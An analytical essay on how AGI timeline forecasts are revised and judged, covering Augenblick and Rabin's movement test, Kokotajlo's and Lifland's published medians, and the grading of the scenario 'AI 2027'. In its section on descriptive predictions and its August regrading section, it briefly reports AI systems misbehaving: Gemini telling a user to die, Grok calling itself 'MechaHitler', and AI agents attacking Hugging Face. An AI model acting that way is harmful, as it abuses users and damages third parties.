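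The forecaster already knows p, and by the rule q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Movement should therefore equal the fall in uncertainty, on average. Someone who keeps changing his mind should be learning, and so becoming more certain on average. If a question is settled, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected movement over the question's whole life is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

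Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, measuring movement as the sum of squared changes. The probability starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 25% times 75%.

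Another forecaster might say 50%, then 70%, then 40%, then 60%. He has changed his mind a lot, with a total movement of 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.17, but his uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24.

This is very weak evidence against the forecaster, because the two quantities have to match only on average. Even the coin tosser, who makes no mistakes, has too much movement half the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that on a question that starts at 50%, a forecaster who makes no mistakes has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the true cut-off is near 1.3. Our forecaster would have to go through the same swings more than seven times to reach even the lower figure. For a proper test of a set of revisions, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which takes about twelve settled questions that all began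 at 50%.

A single series of forecasts can never show that the forecaster moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a candidate who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe, an observer's probability that he wins rises slightly. If no gaffe comes, the total movement is tiny, although the observer has done nothing wrong.

Passing the movement test also doesn't mean that a forecaster is right. In one simulation, forecasters began at 60% when they should have begun at 50%, then responded correctly to all the evidence. Even with 100 questions, the test rejected them only 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. A forecaster with a badly mistaken starting view of AGI could pass just as easily. Someone who bases each forecast on only the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated, but he fails the test because his forecasts never settle.

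### Forecasters and betting markets under the test

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to the geopolitical tournament that produced the superforecasters, in which more than 3,400 people made about 593,000 forecasts on 291 events. The movement in their forecasts was 20% larger than the fall in their uncertainty. Excess movement seems to be a lasting trait, because people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between the halves was 0.71.

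Random errors in what people report would also produce extra movement. But they would explain the whole 20% only if a forecaster with a true belief of 50% typically misreported it by about 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

Betting markets came much closer to the rule. The odds on Betfair, a large British betting exchange, imply a probability that changes throughout a match. Across 7.4 million transactions on about 286,000 sporting events, movement was 4.6% larger than the fall in uncertainty. Most of this excess came from very small trades. Without those trades, the excess was 1.2% overall, though still 16% for American football. A baseball website's automatic forecasts moved about 7% too little.

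These averages don't show how the odds moved within each match. An earlier version of the research, *Movement and Uncertainty Resolution in Beliefs*, found that once high-frequency changes were excluded, the odds moved too much at the beginning of sporting events and too little towards the end. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found the same pattern in over 5 million transactions on five sports, with hockey a partial exception. Options on the American stock market behaved similarly, with prices moving back and forth for months while traders learned very little about where the market would end up.

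Their explanation is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They tested this on 500 people, who received signals that should have moved them from 50% to some higher probability. When the correct probability was below 60%, people moved too far, treating the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong. When it was two-thirds or more, people didn't move far enough.

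Most news about AI is weak evidence about the date of AGI, since it's hard to predict what will exist in ten years from one new model or disappointing quarter. If the pattern holds for AI forecasts, forecasters will react too much to each release and too little to the rare result that should change their minds. This is hard to check because few people regularly publish probabilities for the same definition and deadline, and no AGI question of the kind forecasters care about has been settled.

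### Why a steady drift can be rational

Some people argue that a rational forecast should always be as likely to rise as to fall. Yudkowsky has complained that others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus would do better to predict what its own forecast will be in three years. Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that only the expected change has to be zero. Small changes in one direction can be much more common than changes in the other, as long as the rarer ones are bigger.

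Lewis uses the 2022 French presidential election as an example. In January, he thought Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election. Because Macron was the favourite, the next news was more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%, which satisfies the rule if the chance of good news is two in three. A forecaster who initially favours the correct outcome will therefore usually become more certain of it over time, and his old forecasts will look underconfident.

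Questions with a deadline drift for a simpler reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, and never learns anything that changes this view. These are his forecasts for as long as nothing happens:

| Start of | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 65% | mid-2033 |
| 2028 | 61% | mid-2034 |
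| 2030 | 52% | mid-2036 |
| 2033 | 34% | mid-2039 |
| 2036 | 10% | mid-2042 |

The probability falls every year, and he knew at the start that it probably would. He has still obeyed the rule, because at the start of 2027 there was a 10% chance that his forecast would jump to 100% within the year and a 90% chance that it would fall to 61%, and these average out to 65%.

His median also moves back by exactly one year each year. By 2036 a journalist could write that he has pushed back his date nine times, though he has never changed his mind.

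### The rule does not apply to medians

The forecaster in the table expects his median to move later, and he can't avoid this by moving it now. The same is true of the forecaster in the first section, who gave a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and had a median of 2030. If 2027 passes without it, the remaining probabilities all rise by a quarter, and his new median is 2032. So he knows in advance that his median has an 80% chance of moving two years later, even if he learns nothing else during the year.

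The mean date does obey the rule. His mean of late 2034 is the average of the two dates it could move to, 2027 if the milestone arrives that year (weighted by 20%) and mid-2036 if it doesn't (weighted by 80%). But there is no movement test for a mean date on its own. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person, because dates have no fixed scale like the one from 0 to 100%. A five-year change that is large for one forecaster might be small for another whose forecast stretches over centuries.

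How fast a forecaster's median date should move later depends on the shape of the forecast. If the only news is that the milestone hasn't arrived, the rate equals the yearly chance of arrival now divided by the yearly chance at the median date, each assuming the milestone hasn't arrived by then. Someone who thinks AGI is nearly impossible this year and quite likely around 2035 should hardly move his median as this year passes, so if he moves it by a year, he has changed his mind. Someone who thinks the chance is highest now and will decline should expect to move his median by more than a year every year.

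A reader once asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast. The project replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise. The forecast becomes at least slightly more confident if AI seems to be arriving on schedule or sooner, but the probability spreads over many more years if AI seems to be arriving later. New evidence can therefore make a forecaster less certain, so a wider range in a new forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster is confused.

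### Frequent small revisions

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa uses the same rule to calculate how often people should revise their forecasts. If a forecast of an AI catastrophe starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time, each step adds 0.0001 of movement. The expected total is 0.25, so the forecast takes 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty, or nearly five a week over ten years. If it moves ten points at a time, it takes 25 steps on average.

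In a reply to the post, a critic pointed out that this depends heavily on how evidence arrives. Suppose the 50% reflects a belief that a catastrophe could strike without warning at any time over ten years. The forecast then falls by about 0.1 percentage points in a typical week, and changes by more than a point only if the catastrophe happens. Kwa and the critic eventually agreed that there are reasonable models on both sides, and that people shouldn't aim for a set number of revisions.

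Evidence from real forecasters favours frequent, small revisions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people from the Good Judgment Project who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions over four years, half of which were open for less than three months. The study measured how many different forecasts each person made per question, how far they moved at each revision, and how often they re-entered the same number. The average person made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at each revision.

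To avoid judging habits and accuracy on the same questions, they split each person's questions at random, measured his habits on one half and used them to predict his accuracy on the other. An untrained forecaster with average habits would be expected to have a Brier score of 0.36 on the original scale, or 0.18 on the modern one. The table shows how this expected score changes, on the original scale, when one habit is a standard deviation below or above the average:

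| Habit | Low value | Expected score | High value | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Size of each revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Forecasters who made frequent small revisions scored 0.292 on average, compared with 0.432 for those who made rare large ones. About 85% of this gap came from better discrimination and the rest from better calibration.

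None of this shows that making smaller revisions improves accuracy. People who made small revisions had less to correct because their first forecasts were already more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with different revision sizes. Shrinking every revision by up to 30% made the final forecasts as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% made the final forecasts 0.3% better. People who revised often began with forecasts no better than other people's, but became more accurate than others as a question went on. They also read more news.

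In the one real experiment, the project randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training, which improved their accuracy by roughly 8–10% and made their revisions 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's benefit, with a range from 9% to 55%. But only the training was randomly assigned. It also taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, which would improve their first forecasts and leave them less to revise. The experiment therefore shows that training helps, but not whether smaller revisions themselves improve accuracy.

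The size of a forecaster's revisions is a useful sign of skill, but clearly a weaker one than a track record. Its correlation with accuracy on new questions was 0.45, compared with 0.75 for past accuracy. It might help most with forecasters who have no record yet. Revision size also predicted accuracy among superforecasters, whose revisions averaged 11 points, but the number of revisions no longer did so reliably.

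The finding may not apply to AI. Nearly three-quarters of the questions were about timing and ended without the event happening, so small downward revisions were usually right. On the other questions, the size of revisions was not a statistically significant predictor of accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold where large shifts are common. For example, a small revision after Minerva's jump on MATH would have been a mistake.

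### Two forecasters' published medians

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published unusually complete histories of their AGI forecasts. The AI Futures Project lists these medians, among others:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
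| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's probabilities changed much less between 2018 and 2022 than the 43-year move in his median suggests. The starting date, 2070, is Lifland's rough reconstruction from a Metaculus forecast in which Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040. By early 2020 he had raised this to 40%. The median was so late only because the rest of his probability was spread over such a long period.

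The rule limits how often such a change should happen. A rational forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance has at most a 60% chance of ever giving it 50%, since otherwise the event would happen more than 30% of the time. Kokotajlo crossed 50% for 2040 by the end of 2020, which is not surprising. Lifland's change is more surprising. In 2021, he thought there was a little over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and by mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035. A rational forecaster should make a change that large only about one time in five. This is only mild evidence that his first forecast was too low or that he was slow to revise it, because transformative AI and AGI are not quite the same milestone.

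Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If nothing had happened, the passage of time would have moved it slightly later. But Lewis points out that forecasts of dates usually have a long tail of late years, and that as people learn more, their medians usually move toward the most likely outcome, which is earlier. So even a rational forecaster might move several times in the same direction. A forecaster who is slow to accept surprising news would do this more often. Five moves in a row are therefore some evidence that Lifland was slow to accept such news, though one person's history isn't conclusive.

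Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. Keeping the same date for two years is a real change in belief, although by the standards of Atanasov and colleagues these are repeated forecasts, which are a slightly bad sign. In December 2022 he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving within about four and a half years, and in January 2025 within about two and a half. He must have seen enough progress in between to justify the shorter wait.

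Both men then forecast later dates during 2025 and earlier ones again in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's August update shortened the timelines slightly and added new forecasting methods. By November, both men expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

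Going back and forth like this is less suspicious than it looks. Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2029 had been 60% in April 2025, 42% in January 2026 and 60% again a few months later. His forecast would have moved by 0.065 in total, and he would be as uncertain as when he started. A forecast that starts at 60% should move by 0.24 on average before the question is settled, so these two revisions would make up about a quarter of the expected movement.

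### News, corrected models and changed definitions

A forecaster may change a predicted date because events differed from what he expected, because he found a mistake in his reasoning, or because he is now forecasting something else. Only the first kind of revision shows much about how he responds to evidence, and published revision histories mix all three.

Some of Lifland's revisions were clearly responses to news. He moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In December 2024 he moved it to 2032, partly because scores on RE-Bench were higher than he would have guessed. His reasons for other changes are harder to assess. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038, and he says he moved to 2035 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines.

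From late 2024, more of the changes were due to models. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland said 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something, and added a year to get from there to AGI. Three months later he moved to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, and in November to 2035, because of early results from its replacement.

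Corrections like these are weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing. They show that the earlier number was less reliable than it seemed, though Lifland had partly allowed for this by keeping his own forecast later than his model's. The rule applies to corrections too. A forecaster who doesn't know which way his model is wrong shouldn't expect its next correction to make his date later. If successive corrections move the date in the same direction, he should start to allow for that in advance.

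Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 may reflect both an argument and news. He said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about the gap between benchmarks and real work. But he added that it probably convinced him only because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

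His definitions changed most in his earlier forecasts. The 2018 forecast was about machines matching human intelligence. The November 2020 forecast was about a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so some of the apparent 20-year jump that year may be due to his forecasting a different event. In November 2023 he gave 2027 as the date by which AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The project plots all of these on one graph as AGI forecasts.

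Forecasters can change their assumptions without changing the definition of what they are forecasting. The group's model estimates when AI will reach the time horizon that an automated coder would need. *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) calculates that about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month revision in early 2026 came from lowering that requirement from three years to one. He said he lowered it because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He was responding to news, and an expert's impression of a new system may well be informative. But nobody else can check how impressive the model had to be to change the requirement, or whether a disappointing model would have raised it by as much.

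### What newspapers compared

Press coverage in January 2026 described Kokotajlo as delaying his forecast and made the revision look larger than it was. He had moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2030, about two and a half years. The *Washington Post* compared his old most likely year, 2027, with his new median, which added roughly a year to the apparent delay. Nine months had also passed between the two forecasts. If he thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in each coming year, provided it hadn't already arrived, the passing time alone would have made his median nine months later.

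Several newspapers also reported Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's. The project's website showed the model's results with Lifland's assumptions by default, though the project had labeled them as his. The project has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions.

On the podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's timeline when they started writing. It moved to 2028 only shortly before they published the scenario. A reader who called 2027 his median was therefore using a figure that was a few months out of date.

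### Individuals and changing groups

Other forecasters moved their dates much as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. One forecaster charted the forecasts of people who had published at least two AGI dates between 2023 and April 2026. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd were among those who moved their dates later, and Benjamin Todd was the only person on the chart who moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

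The chart is rough. Its maker decided which definitions of AGI were similar enough to include, rounded the forecasts to four dates and had to guess many of the ranges. People may also be more likely to publish a new forecast when they have something to announce. Still, such a uniform change suggests that the forecasters were responding to the same few events, so their revisions shouldn't count as many separate judgements that AGI is closer.

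The chart at least follows individuals. A group's median can move even if nobody in the group changes their mind. If three people forecast 2030, 2040 and 2060, their median is 2040. If two more people join and both forecast 2030, the median becomes 2030.

This matters for the surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts. In both 2016 and 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2060. In 2023, it gave the same chance by 2047. A 13-year change in one year, just after the release of ChatGPT, probably reflects a real change of opinion. But the three surveys had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents, mostly different people each time, and the 2023 survey invited researchers from a wider range of conferences and journals. The results therefore can't show how many individuals changed their minds, or whether those who did had been slow to notice earlier progress.

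In 2020, the Metaculus median forecast put general AI about fifty years away. By early 2026, the median was about 2033, but a different crowd was answering the same question. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to join, and others leave old forecasts standing for months. Yudkowsky's complaint about predictable revisions may be fair to the crowd without being fair to any individual forecaster, because the median can lag behind events when many users haven't logged in.

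Kokotajlo's history has the opposite weakness, since it covers one person using several definitions. Judging how people revise requires the same people to answer the same question repeatedly, giving a probability for each of several fixed dates. A panel such as LEAP can provide such data if it repeats its questions and reports changes only for members who answered both times.

*We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes something similar for individuals, modelled on how programmers record changes to code. Each forecaster would keep a public file with their full forecast for an agreed milestone and give a reason for every change. The post argues that quarterly updates go out of date too quickly. Anthropic announced its Mythos preview five days after the first update of 2026. Quarterly publication also combines many small changes into one large one, so readers can't tell from the published medians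 whether Kokotajlo revises in small steps or large ones. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group could publish changes as they happened, but was wary of committing to anything that might become a chore.

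## Scenario exercises as forecasts and as games

When a forecaster revises a date, readers can examine only the old date, the new date and the stated reasons. A scenario describes step by step how the future might unfold, so it gives readers much more to check, and they can check many of its claims years before AGI. But some scenarios are meant as predictions, and others are meant to help people prepare.

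In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote several scenarios for the oil market, including one in which producing countries sharply raised their prices. This let managers think about their response before the price shock of 1973. Nobody had to decide which scenario was most likely, and because the scenarios contradicted one another, most were bound to be wrong. A set of scenarios like this is useful if one of them comes close enough to actual events to help managers prepare.

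*AI 2027* is mainly a forecast. Its website calls it the writers' best guess, and they deliberately filled it with dated claims that people could check. But its two endings, one in which the leading AI company slows down and one in which it races ahead, are closer to planning. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a deliberate slowdown. If governments never slow AI down, its dates will be wrong, but that won't be evidence that the writers are poor forecasters.

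### Why detailed stories feel likely

Suppose a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only 11%. Claims about AI usually share causes, which makes the whole story more likely. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true if progress is fast and a 65% chance if progress is slow. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are true rises to 31%. Adding a detail can never make the whole story more probable, however closely the claims are linked.

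People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

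Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example is Linda, a fictional woman with a keen interest in social justice. About 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics object that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That reading can't explain the result at the conference, where neither group saw the other's question. In another experiment, the error became much rarer when the question was how many people in a group of 100 fitted each description. A reader of an AI scenario can use the same method by asking in how many of 100 possible futures each step would happen.

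Breaking an event into parts can also inflate people's estimates of its probability. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. When other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

Tetlock hoped scenario exercises would make experts less overconfident, and reported a test of this in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In one exercise, experts considered possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and worked through stories of how each might come about. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over one. Working through each story had made its outcome seem more plausible, but the experts had not lowered the probabilities of the other outcomes to compensate.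 The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts who were otherwise his best forecasters.

A reader who finishes *AI 2027* and feels that 2027 has become more likely should ask which other years have become less likely. If an equally vivid story about 2040 would have had the same effect, the reader has learned little about timing. The improbability of the whole story isn't evidence against its date, though, because AI could automate coding in 2027 in many other ways.

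### How the writers graded *AI 2027*

In the story, published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses a series of AI agents to speed up its own research. It fully automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of the year. In their February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo described how to turn such a story into a forecast. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory and later checks whether events are roughly following it. If so, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the story and shifts its later dates to match.

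The comparison uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if events are keeping up with the story and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out. In the story, the leading companies reached $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the pace was between a third and a half. In a later discussion, Lifland gave the grade as 44%.

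Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly on schedule. The largest single training run may have been an exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

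The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. The writers expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain. As with the AI Digest forecasts, the benchmark's faulty tests make it hard to know how much of this miss was the forecasters' fault.

Overall, they put the pace at about 65%. The rule for turning a pace into a date is to divide the time between the story's publication and one of its events by the pace, then add the result to the publication date. The story's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, fills 2027, so it starts 1.75 years after publication in April 2025 and ends 2.75 years after. At a pace of 65%, these become 2.7 and 4.2 years, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029.

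The 65% depends on how one averages. There were 15 separate predictions, and seven were about computing power, where events had mostly kept up with the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The same formula turns these into quite different dates:

| Pace | Averaging method | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
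|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | By category, lowest figure | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Their choice was reasonable because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, so seven hits on computing power shouldn't outweigh everything else. The choice also gave them the less flattering result. But it moves the start of the takeoff by almost a year, and most readers would never notice it.

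Time horizons raise a different problem, because it is unclear which prediction to grade. The graph that the writers shared in 2025 contained an error and rose faster than their model. METR's measurements of coding time horizons at 80% success had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The 0.66 figure is the right one for grading what the public saw, and 1.04 is the right one for judging the model.

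Even the better figure is little guide to 2027, because the model's curve gets steeper, reaching a time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The Mythos preview's time horizon was about three hours in spring 2026, so reaching three weeks by December would take five more doublings in about eight months, or one every six or seven weeks. METR found that time horizons doubled about every three and a half months in 2024–2025. AI could therefore match the story's pace in 2025 and fall far behind it in 2026, although time horizons this long may be too hard to measure for anyone to tell whether it has.

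The projection has the same weakness because it assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and adjusting for that with their newer model moved the projected takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the later part of the story also depends on AI greatly accelerating its own development, which had barely begun in 2025. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, an ordinary one that lasts until early 2027 and a sudden break after it. Accurate predictions in the first story are weak evidence for the second, because many people who reject the break would have predicted much the same for 2025.

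### The descriptive predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptive claims to be on pace. In the story, companies advertise AI assistants that can order food or manage a budget, but few people use them. Meanwhile, coding agents begin to change programmers' work. This matches 2025 fairly well. OpenAI released an agent that could book travel, but it never became popular. By September, Anthropic's coding tool was bringing in over $500 million a year in annualized revenue.

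Some of the other successes were easy. One passage explains that companies train models to follow a written specification of how they should behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that this was already true when they published. They were wrong about how close the race between companies would be. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but the real gap between the leading American companies was more like zero to two months. A reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since each was ahead at different things.

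*AI 2027* claimed that AI systems in use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote, written before the incident, excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke. Grok's behaviour was partly provoked and partly its own, so Lifland and Kokotajlo called it a "potential counterexample".

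### The dispute over uplift

The most disputed grade was the 17% for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, because AI speeding up its own development drives the whole takeoff. The overall grade of 65%, in its view, mostly reflected things less closely tied to AI's practical abilities, such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres.

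Kokotajlo replied that the 17% figure came from the writers lowering their estimate of where uplift started, and did not measure how fast it had grown. The AI Futures Project told another reader that it had published before METR's experiment, in which software developers took longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools. The experiment convinced the group that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

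Correcting the starting estimate can greatly change the measured pace of progress. Suppose forecasters think AI makes research 1.2 times as fast today and expect 1.5 times by a certain date. When that date comes, they estimate that the speedup is 1.25 and that the starting figure was really 1.0. The speedup has risen by 0.05 from the original estimate, which is 17% of the predicted pace, but by 0.25 from the corrected one, which is 83%.

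In the same discussion, Lifland said the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be 83% of the predicted pace. His reply and Kokotajlo's can't both match the published grade. Kokotajlo's fits better with the February grading, in which the estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the original estimate for the start of that year.

A lower starting uplift delays the takeoff, but by less than the grade suggests. The AI Futures Project expects uplift minus one, the part of the speed due to AI, to grow exponentially. If that part was half as large as the group first thought, everything that depends on it comes one doubling time later, which Kokotajlo puts at about five months. All these figures are educated guesses, because nobody can observe uplift directly.

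Kokotajlo also pointed out that AI companies' revenue had risen above the story's predictions since February, which is hard to explain unless customers find AI useful. Second Thoughts' writer agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but thought it was also very low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores implied, as one would expect if companies were struggling to put AI to use. The revenue figures fit both views, so they do little to settle the dispute.

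### The August regrading and outside verdicts

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which puts an automated coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would put it in early 2028. He moved his forecast only one month earlier because of this result.

Events caused part of the increase. Revenue had risen, and Lifland had said in the earlier discussion that valuations were about back on trend. He relied on private trading in the companies' shares, which valued OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly over $1 trillion each, as the story had predicted for April 2026. A reader who trusted only official figures put OpenAI at $852 billion.

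But the group had also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Removing predictions that are long past can make sense if the aim is to estimate the current pace, but the 65% and 75% then come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up.

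The largest error was on how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader commenting on their update objected that this impression came from the sort of people who react to AI news, and that most of the public had ignored or dismissed the summer's attack by AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. One of the group agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey over the group's impressions.

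He also relayed a better argument for leaving the measure out, that public awareness of AI doesn't speed up or slow down its progress. The measure is relevant to how well the group predicted the world, but not to when AI will automate coding. Removing it would have produced earlier dates. The argument is right, but it would have been more convincing if it had been made before anyone knew the result. When forecasters publish a scenario they plan to use in this way, they should mark which predictions bear on timing.

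The descriptive predictions for 2026 had mixed results. The group thought the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was accurate, but the section on mid-2026 was less so. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and American companies had not secured their systems against criminal gangs and insiders. The group called the claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind "basically right". Its original post estimated the gap at four months, and a later version changed this to seven but kept the verdict.

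An independent tracker followed 53 predictions from the story. By spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The tracker's maintainer reported that 51% were confirmed, ahead or on track. If we leave out the 22 that were emerging or not yet testable, the share is 27 out of 31, or 87%. Neither figure is comparable with the 65%, which measures speed. If everything in a story came true at half the expected speed, nearly every prediction would be behind schedule, even though the writers had understood where events were heading.

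The tracker's maintainer noticed that dangers were arriving sooner than the general abilities that were supposed to cause them. Anthropic reported that its Mythos preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before an AI does something similar in the scenario. This suggests a weakness in using a single pace to compare the scenario with reality. If hacking ability is a year early and other abilities are late, speeding up or slowing down the whole timeline will not make the scenario match events.

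### The argument over the model behind the story

The story's predictions have been graded, and critics have also examined how the writers reached them. In June 2025 a computational physicist, writing under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the model that supported the story's date for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger. He argued that the model gave an impression of rigour that neither the data nor the arguments could support, but he did not offer a rival date.

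The simpler version of the model starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. It gives a weight of 40–45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many of them take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

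Suppose a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. On the superexponential curve, growth from 15 minutes to that horizon takes about 34 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes about 45. With ordinary exponential growth, the times would be about 58 and 220 months. The measured ability of today's systems therefore hardly affects the forecast if the superexponential curve is used.

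The writers had argued that time horizons should grow faster as they lengthen, because going from week-long to year-long tasks might require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. The physicist doubted this, since language models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. Neither side had data on tasks of that length. Even if growth does speed up, it doesn't follow that each doubling will take exactly 10% less time, but the original model allowed no uncertainty about that number.

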